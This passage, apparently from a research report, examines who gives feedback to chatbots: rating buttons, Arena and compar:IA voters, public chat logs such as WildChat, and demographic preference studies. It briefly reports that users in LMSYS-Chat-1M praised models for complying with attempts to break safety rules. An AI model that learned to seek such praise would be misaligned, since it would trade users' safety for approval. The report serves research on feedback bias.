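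Four of the five inexperienced users said they had not known they could give feedback, and some said ChatGPT had never asked them for any. They gave up when an answer was unsatisfactory. Five people are too few to estimate a rate from, but their accounts fit the survey's finding about unawareness and suggest that this lack of awareness may be concentrated among the people a company already hears from least.

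A better interface can lead people to give more feedback. In a second study, Sharma and colleagues had 20 people complete two writing tasks, one with ChatGPT and the other with a modified version that let them highlight passages, comment on them and get help with wording a complaint. Participants gave more and better feedback with the modified version, so their silence on an ordinary chatbot can't be entirely due to having nothing to say. However, the experiment set them a task and a minimum time of 20 minutes, so it is uncertain how many people would use such tools at home.

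Satisfied users may also give no feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that only 1.25 percent of users' messages in its collection of chatbot conversations contained positive feedback, such as "thank you", because satisfied users often just end the conversation. At Google, too, a language model that assessed the mood of developers' messages labelled about 7 percent negative and only 1 percent positive. Nam and colleagues suggest that people have to point out a fault to get a better answer, but gain nothing by giving praise.

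Thumbs ratings, unlike typed reactions, lean positive. About three-quarters or more of the Claude ratings were positive, and on the website that reviews research papers, likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.4 to 1. The comparison with typed reactions is loose because the products and users differ. The contrast may arise because people type complaints while they still need something from the chatbot and press a thumb once they have finished. If so, a developer who relied on thumbs would get quite a different impression of users from one who relied on typed reactions, and neither would learn much about people who left without giving feedback.

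### What only the companies could publish

Outside researchers can interview people about their habits, but they cannot find out who gave the ratings a company has stored. The company often can, from account and device details. OpenAI could break down ratings by country, age group and type of first name, as it already does for messages, without revealing anyone's identity or conversations.

To be useful, such a table would need four numbers for each age group, country and language: how many people use the chatbot, how many answers they receive, how many users have rated at least one answer, and how many ratings they have given. With these numbers, researchers could distinguish between possible reasons for a group's low share of ratings. Suppose Portuguese speakers make up 10 percent of a chatbot's users and receive 10 percent of its answers, but give only 4 percent of the ratings. If they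 also make up 10 percent of the people who have ever rated an answer, they are as likely as other users to rate at least once but do it less often. If they make up only 4 percent of those people, they are less likely to rate at all, perhaps because the button's label is badly translated or their version of the app lacks the button.

Anthropic would also have to show how unevenly the ratings are spread among individuals, for example by publishing the share that comes from the most active 1 percent of raters. It would have to count each person's ratings before removing the user IDs.

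Without such figures, it is unclear how much feedback each age group gives. Users aged 18 to 25 sent about 46 percent of the ChatGPT messages from adults who stated their age. If every age group rated the same fraction of answers, these users would also have given about 46 percent of the ratings from those adults. The actual share might be 30 percent or 70 percent, and only OpenAI can check.

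## Who votes in chatbot comparison arenas?

Comparison arenas publish more of their ratings than chatbot companies do, so outsiders can count the votes and see how unevenly people cast them, but they know much less about who the voters are. The best-known site, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company, known for a time as LMArena. Developers use it to test unreleased models under code names. Arena tells visitors that their reactions can influence which of these models "move forward", so voters may affect both how models rank and which ones the public gets to use.

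### From a question to a ranking

In Arena's Battle mode, a visitor types any question and the site picks two models to answer it. The answers appear side by side without the models' names. The visitor can keep chatting with both models before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the names after the vote. In the project's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose comparisons over scores because a large crowd is unlikely to apply one marking scheme consistently. They also filtered out conversations that named a model or its maker.

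Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models, but Arena scores whole models rather than single answers. Suppose model A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, or odds of 3 to 1, and B wins 80 of 120 against C, or odds of 2 to 1. Multiplying these gives A odds of 6 to 1 against C, an 86 percent chance of winning, even if nobody has compared the two. Real results rarely fit together this neatly, so Arena uses the scores that make the actual votes most probable.

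The scoring method finds the scores that minimize the sum of −log *p* over all votes, where *p* is the probability the scores gave to the actual outcome of each vote. Chiang and colleagues gave more weight to votes on pairs of chatbots that the site seldom showed, so that its choice of pairs would not distort the scores. Their formula has no such weight for voters, so people who vote more often have more influence on the scores.

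Chiang and colleagues tested a way to catch careless or malicious voters. It compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs and flags anyone whose votes differ too much. They tried it on 25 people who had typed repetitive or meaningless questions, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary voters. At a strict setting, it flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly. At a looser setting, it caught 21 of the 25 bad voters but also flagged eight ordinary ones. Such a filter could exclude people with sincere but unusual tastes, because it checks only how much their votes differ from earlier ones.

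### How many people cast the votes

The early counts of Arena's voters are counts of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), by LMSYS, the research group that first ran the site, calls them IP addresses. Chiang and colleagues wrote of "users" but also identified them by address. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses a public log of votes up to August 2024 that uses a scrambled code for each address.

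| Count up to | Votes | "Users" | Votes per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 53,000 | 19,000 | 2.8 |
| January 2024 | 243,329 | 90,051 | 2.7 |
| August 2024 | 1,795,852 | 491,867 | 3.7 |

The true number of people could be higher or lower than the table suggests, because everyone in a university building may share an IP address, while one person who votes from home, from work and on a phone may have three.

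Activity is also very unequal, which the averages don't show. In the part of the log that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, the most active 1 percent of addresses cast 22 percent of the votes. Each of them cast at least 55 votes, compared with about 2.5 for the rest. The 6 percent of addresses that appeared over a period of a month or more cast 29 percent of the votes. Some of the busiest addresses may be shared networks, in which case voting is less unequal among people than among addresses.

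Regular voters judge somewhat differently from newcomers. Chen and colleagues looked only at pairs of models whose versions had never changed, so only the voters, their questions or the site could have shifted the verdicts. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17 percent over the period and rose by 1.7 percentage points a month for the same pair. It rose by a similar amount among votes from the same address, so a change in who was voting cannot explain all of the increase. Within the same month, votes from addresses with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than other votes.

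Despite this growing harshness, among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won about as often at the end of the period as at the start. If regulars differ from newcomers only in being harder to satisfy, their extra votes would barely change the ranking. But Chen and colleagues did not compare a ranking made by regulars with one made by newcomers, so the two groups might still favour different models.

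### Users who don't vote

According to LMArena (2025), visitors had cast more than 3 million votes by April 2025. Later figures are much larger and hard to reconcile. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, from January 2026, reported 50 million votes since May 2025, including votes on images and video. At about the same time, Senkut, Deng and colleagues at Felicis, an investor in LMArena, reported over 4 million comparisons a month in *Benchmarking and Advancing the Progress of All AI Models*. That rate would give about 32 million in eight months. Neither announcement defines a vote, and the larger total may include votes that don't count towards a ranking.

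Senkut and colleagues say "more than 5 million people" make these comparisons each month. There are only roughly 4 million comparisons a month, so at least a million of those people must have made none. If each voter made three a month, there would be about 1.3 million voters, or roughly a quarter of the users.

Conversations far outnumber votes. In January 2026 the company's press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, reported more than 60 million conversations a month, or about 15 for every comparison that Felicis counted. Later that year Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported totals of 82 million votes and 700 million conversations in *$100M in eight months*, or about one vote for every nine conversations. Angelopoulos also put monthly visitors at more than 10 million.

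These rates are much higher than the 2 percent of conversations in which Google's developers rated an answer, but they don't measure how many visitors decline to vote when they could. Besides Battle mode, Arena has a Direct mode, in which people chat with one model they choose and can't vote. In a third mode, Side by Side, they choose both models and can vote, but those votes don't affect the ranking.

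Published counts of users can mix voters with people who only chat. *VisionArena*, a dataset of conversations about images, covers 73,000 users, but only 30,000 of its 230,000 conversations are battles with votes. The press release's claim of users in 150 countries doesn't include each country's share, so it doesn't show whether a tenth or nine-tenths of the users live in the United States.

### Hobbyists, men and other guesses

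Arena's voters chose to take part rather than being sampled from a list. Chiang and colleagues say they attracted people by offering free use of more than 50 models, and kept them interested with updated rankings, blog posts, datasets and tweets. Voting spiked when they added models or updated the ranking. They estimated that more than a million people had visited by March 2024, but only about 90,000 addresses had voted by January, so most visitors had probably never voted.

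The claim that Arena's voters are mostly technical people can be traced to a prediction. In discussing the limits of their work, Chiang and colleagues wrote that they "anticipate" a user base consisting mainly of "LLM hobbyists and researchers" (LLMs, or large language models, are the models behind chatbots). They reported no survey of occupations. Their expectation was reasonable for a research project that advertised itself through blog posts and datasets, but it may no longer hold. In January 2026 LMArena reported that its community had grown more than 25-fold over the year, which would mean that at most 4 percent of its members had belonged a year earlier.

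People also come to the site for different reasons now. Senkut and colleagues attribute its popularity with consumers to free access to the newest and most powerful models. That could attract students and others who can't afford a subscription, as well as enthusiasts. Arena describes its community as ranging from "AI enthusiasts and students" to "everyday users", but gives no figures for any group.

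The claim that most voters are men is a guess, because the vote log that Chen and colleagues used contains no information on sex. The guess may well have been right in 2023, when ChatGPT's users also seem to have been mostly men. But men are no longer a majority of ChatGPT's users, and their majority on Arena may have shrunk too.

### What Arena knows about a voter

Arena's privacy policy lists personal information the company may collect, including age, date of birth, country, city and postal code. The list does not name sex, education or occupation, but it does include "biographical details" and interests that people add to their profiles, where some may mention a job or degree. Arena may also add information from data providers or from the accounts people use to log in, such as Google accounts.

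The policy describes the data Arena may hold, but Arena may hold much less on a typical voter. It doesn't show how many people give their age or whether Arena analyses votes by age. An older LMArena FAQ said votes were "not connected to personally identifiable information". The current FAQ says only that Arena removes identifying details from data it shares. Arena may therefore be able to link some votes to ages and countries internally, but there is no sign that it has done so.

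Researchers outside the company have less data. For each vote, the 2024 log gives the two models, the result, the time, the language of the question and the scrambled address. It also has labels for features such as code, mathematics and difficulty, but nothing about the voter. Between May 2025 and January 2026, LMArena released about 145,000 battles, about 0.3% of the 50 million votes it claimed for those months.

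Paid studies can collect data that arenas don't. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific and aimed to include particular age, ethnic and political groups.

### What a question reveals about the person asking

Without demographic records, people sometimes infer who the voters are from the language and subject of their questions. Chiang and colleagues found that 77 percent of conversations up to January 2024 were in English and 5 percent in Chinese. The data covered 149 languages, but no other language reached 2 percent. In the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, most of them from 2024, English accounted for 57 percent. The lower share suggests that voting had spread among speakers of other languages, but the comparison is rough because the second figure leaves out models whose versions could change, and the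 two teams may have identified languages differently.

Language is a weak guide to where someone lives. A question in French could come from France, Senegal or Canada, or from a student in Japan practising French. People who speak another language at home may also write to a chatbot in English. So the 77 percent figure does not mean that 77 percent of voters were native English speakers, let alone American. Because the figure is a share of conversations, a few very active people can also raise it.

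The subjects of questions are also a poor guide to voters' occupations. Chiang and colleagues sorted questions into 600 topics, among them poetry, recipes, pet care and databases, and found that the largest made up only 1 percent of questions. This is evidence of diverse use, as they argued, but one person can ask about both recipes and databases. Sorting questions so finely also makes every topic look small. Programming was split among several topics, including web development, databases and beginners' Python (a programming language), so its total share could be much larger than 1 percent.

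LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* assigns every question to one or more of 23 fields of work and publishes separate rankings for eight large ones, including law and medicine. The medical ranking reflects votes on medical questions, and the voters may be doctors, patients or worried parents.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, runs an arena in which it knows people's professions. It found a strong correlation between people's professions and the subjects they asked about. Even so, only 34.5 percent of health workers' requests for knowledge were about health and medicine. Suppose that 5 percent of an arena's voters are health workers, that about a third of their questions concern health, compared with 5 percent of everyone else's, and that all voters ask equally many questions. Health workers will then have written only about 27 percent of the health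 questions, so guessing that the writer of a health question is a health worker would usually be wrong.

### The case for arena votes

Arena's operators have good arguments for their method. Anyone can take part, and hiding the models' names prevents people from voting for a favourite brand. Visitors ask their own questions, so the site tests models on a wider range of problems than a researcher would probably write. LMArena estimated that around 70 percent of each month's questions were new, which makes it hard for a developer to prepare a model for them. The company also argues that unpaid voters are motivated by real interest and include experts "you can't hire through labeling firms".

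Because voters are unpaid, they have no financial reason to rush through comparisons, but Arena also misses people who would give an opinion only if paid. Hiding the chatbots' names makes each vote fairer but doesn't change who votes. Angelopoulos compares Arena with a democracy, calling voting "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". In most elections, though, each voter has one vote, while Arena doesn't limit how many times a person can vote.

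Chiang and colleagues also checked the quality of the votes. They asked Berkeley graduate students, as experts, to judge the answers from 160 random battles between GPT-4 Turbo, then the top model, and weaker models. The experts didn't know the models' names, checked facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the original voters 73 to 83 percent of the time and with each other 79 to 90 percent of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters who overlooked factual errors.

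Chance could explain much of the 73 percent agreement, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of these battles whoever was judging. Against Llama-2-13B, for example, it won 81 percent according to voters and 89 percent according to the first expert. If voters and the expert had chosen independently at those rates, they would have agreed in 0.81 × 0.89 + 0.19 × 0.11 of the battles, or about 75 percent. The table gives the same calculation for each comparison.

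| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Voters compared with | Actual agreement | Expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | First expert | 73% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Second expert | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | First expert | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Second expert | 83% | 71% |

The calculation assumes no ties, and allowing for them would probably lower the figures in the last column. Even so, the check is better evidence that voters and experts pick the same overall winner than that they agree about individual answers. It also can't show whether voters resemble the public, because Berkeley graduate students don't resemble it either.

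### France's public arena

The French government runs its own arena, compar:IA, to collect questions and votes in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had more than 300,000 visitors and collected over 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026. About 89 percent of the questions were in French and 9 percent in English.

Visitors tick a box to let the site reuse their data and can then start without an account. The site records no age, occupation, education or location. It keeps only short-lived session codes, so no one can tell from the published data how many votes came from the same person over several months. Termignon and colleagues accept that, without demographic data, they can't compare groups of users or reweight the votes to match the population. They chose this design to protect privacy and to avoid putting off people with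 little experience of AI.

Termignon and colleagues nevertheless believe that their users are more interested in AI and digital tools than most people, and that publicity through schools and other institutions reinforces this. They also suspect that the site gets few questions about work because it warns people that it may publish what they type. Science, technology and education account for 32 percent of the subjects, which they tentatively attribute to heavy use in teaching.

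That use may soon change who votes. Pix, a national service that teaches and certifies digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course. Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use it this way in 2026, five times the number of people who had visited the site by February. Students who vote as part of a course are not self-selected the way Arena's visitors are, and they may include many who would never have looked for such a site. But if most of them vote, the French ranking will largely reflect the preferences of students doing coursework.

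Some votes come from comparisons in which users chose the models as well as the winner. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined 137,293 votes from French conversations in which the user had picked a winner. The site had paired the models at random in 72 percent of them, and users had chosen the pair in 19 percent.

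## Whose conversations are in the public chat logs?

Published collections of chatbot conversations, or chat log corpora, are the main public record of what people ask chatbots and how they react to the answers. Projects such as *WildFeedback* (2024) identify users' reactions in these conversations and use them to train models. A person who typed "that's wrong" in 2023 may therefore have influenced a model without clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

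Much of this research relies on WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT. None is a random sample of chatbot use, and WildChat, which outsiders have examined most closely, differs a great deal from ordinary use.

### Free access, demonstrations and shared links

To create WildChat, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots on Hugging Face, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Anyone could use them free and without an account after agreeing to let the researchers collect and publish the conversations. The 2024 release holds 1,039,785 conversations and runs to April 2024. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Its public version holds about 3.2 million conversations and leaves out those that a filter flagged as toxic.

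The offer probably attracted people who knew Hugging Face, wanted GPT-4 without paying, or couldn't get an OpenAI account, and put off people who minded having their conversations published. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) repeats a guess by WildChat's creators that its users are more technically literate than most, but the users are anonymous, so nobody knows their age, sex or education.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, published a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 on the website that hosted Chatbot Arena and a demonstration of Vicuna, a chatbot from the same group. Visitors could also chat with a single model, and nearly half of the conversations were with one version of Vicuna, the site's default. Many of these visitors may just have wanted a free chatbot, but other researchers often treat the published conversations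 as tests of the models. Liu and colleagues write that people used the site to evaluate models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) calls the conversations "evaluation sessions".

ShareGPT holds conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share through a website of that name. Suh and Chang (2026) point out in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* that public sharing may favour particular users, and particular conversations from each of them. People probably share answers that impressed or amused them more often than routine ones. Their choices also affected Vicuna, because its developers trained it on ShareGPT conversations.

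A newer collection, ShareChat, contains publicly shared conversations from five products, but the number from each varies widely. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that one version has 94,086 conversations from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude.

The method of collection also affects which of a person's conversations end up in the logs. Zhao and colleagues ran the same OpenAI moderation tool on all three older collections. It flagged 6 percent of users' messages in WildChat, 3 percent in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.2 percent in ShareGPT. Most of the toxic messages in WildChat were sexual. Someone might well have such a conversation on an anonymous website but never post it through a sharing service.

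### Countries and languages

Zhao and colleagues looked up the location of WildChat users' IP addresses before scrambling them for publication.

| Location of WildChat users' IP addresses | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 21.6% |
| Russia | 15.6% |
| China | 10.0% |
| Hong Kong | 4.6% |
| United Kingdom | 3.8% |
| Germany | 3.6% |
| France | 3.4% |
| Japan | 1.9% |
| Canada | 1.9% |
| Elsewhere | 33.6% |

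A quarter of WildChat's users were in Russia or China, where OpenAI does not operate. WildChat therefore includes people whose thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings OpenAI could not have received. India, the world's most populous country, is not among the nine places listed. The locations are approximate, since someone in China using a VPN may appear to be in Hong Kong or the United States.

LMSYS-Chat-1M includes a language label for each conversation but no country or address. Zhao and colleagues compared the languages in the three collections by counting turns, a turn being one user message and the chatbot's reply.

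| Language | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.9% | 78.0% | 92.4% |
| Chinese | 13.4% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Russian | 11.6% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| French | 3.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| German | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Other | 14.7% | 11.3% | 4.9% |

The "other" row conceals Portuguese, which was the second most common language in LMSYS-Chat-1M according to Zheng and colleagues.

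English has a smaller share of WildChat when measured by conversations instead of turns. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports 478,498 English conversations, or 46 percent of the total. If both counts identified English in the same way, English conversations averaged about 2.9 turns and the rest about 2.2. A random sample of turns would therefore give English speakers somewhat more weight than a random sample of conversations. Many researchers analyse only the English conversations, which excludes more than half of WildChat, including nearly everything its users wrote in Russian or Chinese.

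Even the English conversations differ from one collection to another. Suh and Chang took 50,000 from each of seven collections and trained a classifier to identify a conversation's source from the user's messages alone. It was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing. When they matched conversations from pairs of collections by topic, type of request, kind of follow-up and length, accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points. So reweighting LMSYS-Chat-1M to match WildChat's mix of topics would still leave the conversations noticeably different.

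These differences partly reflect the years and models the collections cover, as well as the people in them. They can still affect judgements of chatbots, because developers increasingly test chatbots on simulated users, which are language models trained to imitate the people in these logs. Suh and Chang found that chatbots' scores, and the gaps between those scores, varied substantially depending on which collection the simulated users were trained on.

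### Counting people by their addresses

The 2024 release of WildChat came from 204,736 IP addresses and LMSYS-Chat-1M from 210,479. Addresses are as poor a stand-in for people here as in counts of arena voters, though researchers often call them "users". When Zhao and colleagues joined WildChat's separate turns into conversations, they found that some people's addresses changed partway through a conversation, probably because their internet connection had changed.

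In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) tried to remove shared addresses from WildChat-4.8M. They dropped any address that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, or that had more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses, fewer than 0.2 percent of the total, but 677,000 conversations, or 21 percent. The removed addresses averaged 218 conversations each. Some may have belonged to universities or companies, and others to a single heavy user. The filter would also remove a single person who used four languages, such as a translator.

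Many of the conversations in WildChat-4.8M apparently came from programs that people had connected to the free chatbot. Hicke and Tomlinson call a conversation "templated" if at least 100 conversations in the collection begin with the same 500 characters. By this definition, 39 percent of the collection is templated. The most common template, which appears about 200,000 times, is an instruction to play an AI named Zexy in an online group chat. Another is an instruction to decide, as a recruiter, whether a text is a job advertisement.

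Most of this traffic arrived after September 2024, in bursts that also brought huge numbers of new addresses, so one person running a program may look like thousands of users. The 2024 release has about five conversations per address, and the larger release has fewer than two. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis.

Use was already concentrated before the bursts. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 211,414 WildChat conversations from before May 2024 that began with a request. Just 2,032 addresses had at least ten conversations spread over at least 15 days, and they accounted for 28 percent of these conversations. Addresses with three conversations or fewer accounted for 34 percent, so there were at least 24,000 of them. The 2,032 regular addresses were therefore no more than about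 6 percent of all addresses.

### WildChat users and Bing users

Hicke and Tomlinson also compared WildChat with Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. Tomlinson works at Microsoft, so they had access to conversations that outsiders cannot see. They followed about 12,000 people who used Copilot in English between April and September 2024 and had not used it in the previous three months. They identified people by logins and cookies, which were more reliable than IP addresses. Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so the researchers sampled about 250 people for each number of active days to include enough frequent users. They then used a language model to label each conversation by subject and purpose.

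The table shows the share of each chatbot's conversations that were on selected subjects, for people who used it on 1 to 10 days and for people who used it on 26 days or more.

| Subject | Copilot, 1–10 days | Copilot, 26+ days | WildChat, 1–10 days | WildChat, 26+ days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
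| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Even among occasional users, the share of conversations devoted to creative writing was six times as large on WildChat as on Copilot, and the share devoted to programming was nearly three times as large. WildChat's occasional users seldom asked about travel or their homes. For most of these subjects, the share among Copilot's frequent users was between the shares among Copilot's occasional users and WildChat's users.

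Hicke and Tomlinson measured the gap between WildChat and Copilot with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises as they differ more. For the subjects of conversations, WildChat's divergence was 0.28 from Copilot's occasional users and 0.19 from its frequent users. For the purposes of conversations, it was 0.34 and 0.26. They conclude that WildChat greatly overrepresents "power" users. That seems right, but WildChat still differs noticeably from even Copilot's frequent users.

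Part of the gap must come from differences between the products. People go to a search engine to look things up, and at the start of the study simple factual questions made up 62 percent of Copilot tasks. Another 5 percent were attempts to reach a website, for example by typing "facebook", which hardly anyone would do on WildChat. Bing Copilot is therefore an imperfect standard for ordinary chatbot use. The difference between occasional and frequent Copilot users is harder to attribute to the product, because both groups used the same one.

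WildChat's occasional users may include some frequent users, because a frequent user whose IP address changes every few days appears in the data as several occasional users. This could explain why the two WildChat groups look so alike, but it doesn't affect the comparison between WildChat as a whole and Copilot.

Occasional Copilot users mostly did not come to resemble power users with practice. People who became frequent users already behaved differently in their first conversations, and individuals changed little over the six months. Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much as individuals did, because newcomers had different habits from those who had joined earlier. Old chat logs therefore underrepresent both occasional users and people who took up chatbots later.

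### Work in the Australian conversations

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 37,845 conversations in WildChat-4.8M that came from Australian addresses. It classified 61 percent as work-related, compared with 37 percent of ChatGPT use worldwide in OpenAI's Signals data. The paper suggests that Australians may have a distinctive, task-oriented way of using ChatGPT, but warns that WildChat is not nationally representative and that the comparison is not controlled.

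Location can't explain the whole gap. Ma and colleagues applied the same classifier to random samples of 8,000 WildChat conversations from other countries and found that 84 percent were work-related in China, 53 percent in Canada, 51 percent in the United States and 41 percent in the United Kingdom. All of these exceed the worldwide Signals figure. Random sampling would usually move each figure by only about a point, so the 20-point difference between Australia and the United Kingdom is not due to chance. Because the two countries are similar, the difference may have more to do with who found WildChat in each country than with national habits.

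The difference in time periods probably explains some of the gap. WildChat goes back to April 2023, and Chatterji and colleagues found that work's share of ChatGPT messages later fell. They put that share at 47 percent in June 2024, which would still leave a gap of 14 points, but it may have been higher before then.

Classification could explain more of the difference. Ma and colleagues used the same test for work as OpenAI's researchers but did not check the results by hand on their own data. Their classifier labelled 80 percent of "practical guidance" conversations as work, though that category includes tutoring, health advice and how-to questions, so it may have mislabelled schoolwork and personal projects as employment. Ma and colleagues also counted conversations, while OpenAI reports shares of messages, so a long personal chat counts once in their figures and several times in OpenAI's.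 Signals also lacks business accounts, which would probably have raised its figure for work.

Other features of the Australian conversations suggest that many came from a few sources. About 11 percent are in Persian and 3 percent in Yoruba, a West African language. "Self-expression", which includes small talk and role play, made up less than 10 percent of conversations in most months of 2023 and 2024 but reached 60 percent in June 2025. Ma and colleagues think people may have started using ChatGPT in more personal ways as they grew used to it. Automated traffic like the Zexy messages could also explain the rise, since Hicke and Tomlinson found bursts of it in WildChat from late 2024 and Ma and colleagues don't mention removing it. Conversations labelled as greetings and chitchat averaged only 1.05 turns, which is very short for casual conversation. Templated messages could also have raised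 or lowered the share of work-related conversations, depending on what the programs sending them were for.

### Praise and complaints in the replies

Because so few users click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, researchers have searched the logs for feedback that users typed. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, began by reading 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M in which the user had sent at least two messages. They found feedback in 77 of the conversations (35 percent), some of which contained more than one instance. Of the 101 instances, 37 were repeated or reworded requests, 31 pointed out a mistake, 24 asked for clarification and only nine were positive.

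They then used a language model to search the whole collection. It flagged 173,859 cases in about 115,000 conversations, or 12 percent of the million. The model was not very accurate. In the conversations that the researchers had read themselves, 58 of the 134 cases it flagged were real, and it missed 43 of the 101 real ones.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It labelled 82 percent neutral, 17 percent negative and 1 percent positive. Liu and colleagues, who read far fewer conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, counted more than half of users' later messages as feedback. The difference probably comes largely from what counts as a complaint. Liu and colleagues' categories include requests for something missing from an answer, such as a label on a chart, whereas Peng and colleagues' model may have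 classified many of these requests as neutral.

The little praise in these logs may come from unusual users. Liu and colleagues found that the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many users who gave praise were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. Training a model to earn more of this praise could make it less safe. In WildChat, by contrast, praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests.

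Searching users' replies for feedback includes more people than counting thumbs ratings. If each of a person's conversations has a 10 percent chance of containing typed feedback, roughly the rate that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found, 65 percent of people would have given some after ten conversations. If the chance of a thumbs rating is 2 percent, as at Google, only 18 percent would have given one. Typed feedback also includes people who have never noticed the rating buttons.

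Searching users' replies for feedback still leaves out anyone who asks one question and leaves after reading the answer. About two-thirds of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 59 percent of those in WildChat contain only one message from the user, so there is no reply to search. Some of these users got what they wanted and others gave up. Typed feedback also comes disproportionately from people who have many long conversations, and in a public corpus it comes only from people who found the website that collected the chats.

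Training on feedback from more of these users may still produce a better model. Peng and colleagues extracted about 186,000 reactions from WildChat and trained reward models that did about as well as conventional ones on several standard tests. With the same number of examples, reward models trained on reactions from ten times as many users did better. The tests measured whether the models could pick the better of two answers, not whether they agreed with the public. The result therefore supports gathering feedback from many people, but it doesn't show that WildChat's users are the right people to ask.

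Researchers also decide which complaints to believe. When users were annoyed because the chatbot had refused a request, Peng and colleagues had a language model judge whether the refusal was justified, then corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3 percent of the total. Without this step, the smaller of their reward models was much more permissive. It preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer only 29 percent of the time, instead of 90 percent, but its accuracy in preferring helpful answers to harmless questions rose from 72 to 97 percent.

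## Do age, country, language and politics change which answers people prefer?

Researchers can test whether the people missing from chatbot feedback would have judged answers differently by recruiting raters and asking about their backgrounds. Most thumbs ratings, arena votes and chat logs can't be used for this because they come without a record of who produced them.

Even when groups disagree, leaving some people out may change the result very little. Suppose people over 55 prefer chatbot A to chatbot B 45 percent of the time, and everyone else prefers A 55 percent of the time. If over-55s make up 40 percent of the public, A wins 51 percent of the public's comparisons. If they make up only 10 percent of the raters, A wins 54 percent of the raters' comparisons. The 3-point error is the gap between over-55s' share of the public and their share of the raters (30 percentage points) multiplied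 by the gap between the two groups' preferences (10 points). A wins either way, but if both groups had preferred A two points less often, it would have lost among the public with 49 percent and still won among the raters with 52 percent.

### A recruited sample of Americans and Britons

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow measured such gaps in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, using a method they call HUMAINE. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and filled quotas for 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the United States and five in Britain. Participants chose their own topics, and each message they typed went to two unnamed chatbots at once. After at least three turns they picked an overall winner or declared a tie, and did the same for four narrower qualities, such as reasoning and style. The study covered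 28 models.

The statistical model behind the ranking gives each chatbot one overall score, plus an adjustment for each age band, ethnic group and political group. For a particular rater, chatbot A's advantage over chatbot B is

η = (difference in overall scores) + (difference in that rater's group adjustments)/√3

and the chance that A wins is e^η/(e^η + e^−η + ν), where a larger ν makes ties more common. Suppose A and B have equal overall scores, but A's adjustment is 0.2 higher than B's among the youngest raters and 0.2 lower among the oldest. If evenly matched chatbots tie 10 percent of the time, A beats B by 50 percent to 40 among the youngest and loses by the same margin among the oldest.

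Age divided the raters most. On average, a model's rank in an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best model, and also led among older people in the United States and Britain. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

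Shifts in rank can make small differences look large. HUMAINE scores each model by how many of its 27 rivals it would be expected to beat, counting a tie as half. Below the top two, the models' margins of uncertainty overlap. If ten models were spread evenly over one point, a change of half a point could move one of them about five places, even though half a point is less than 2 percent of the maximum score.

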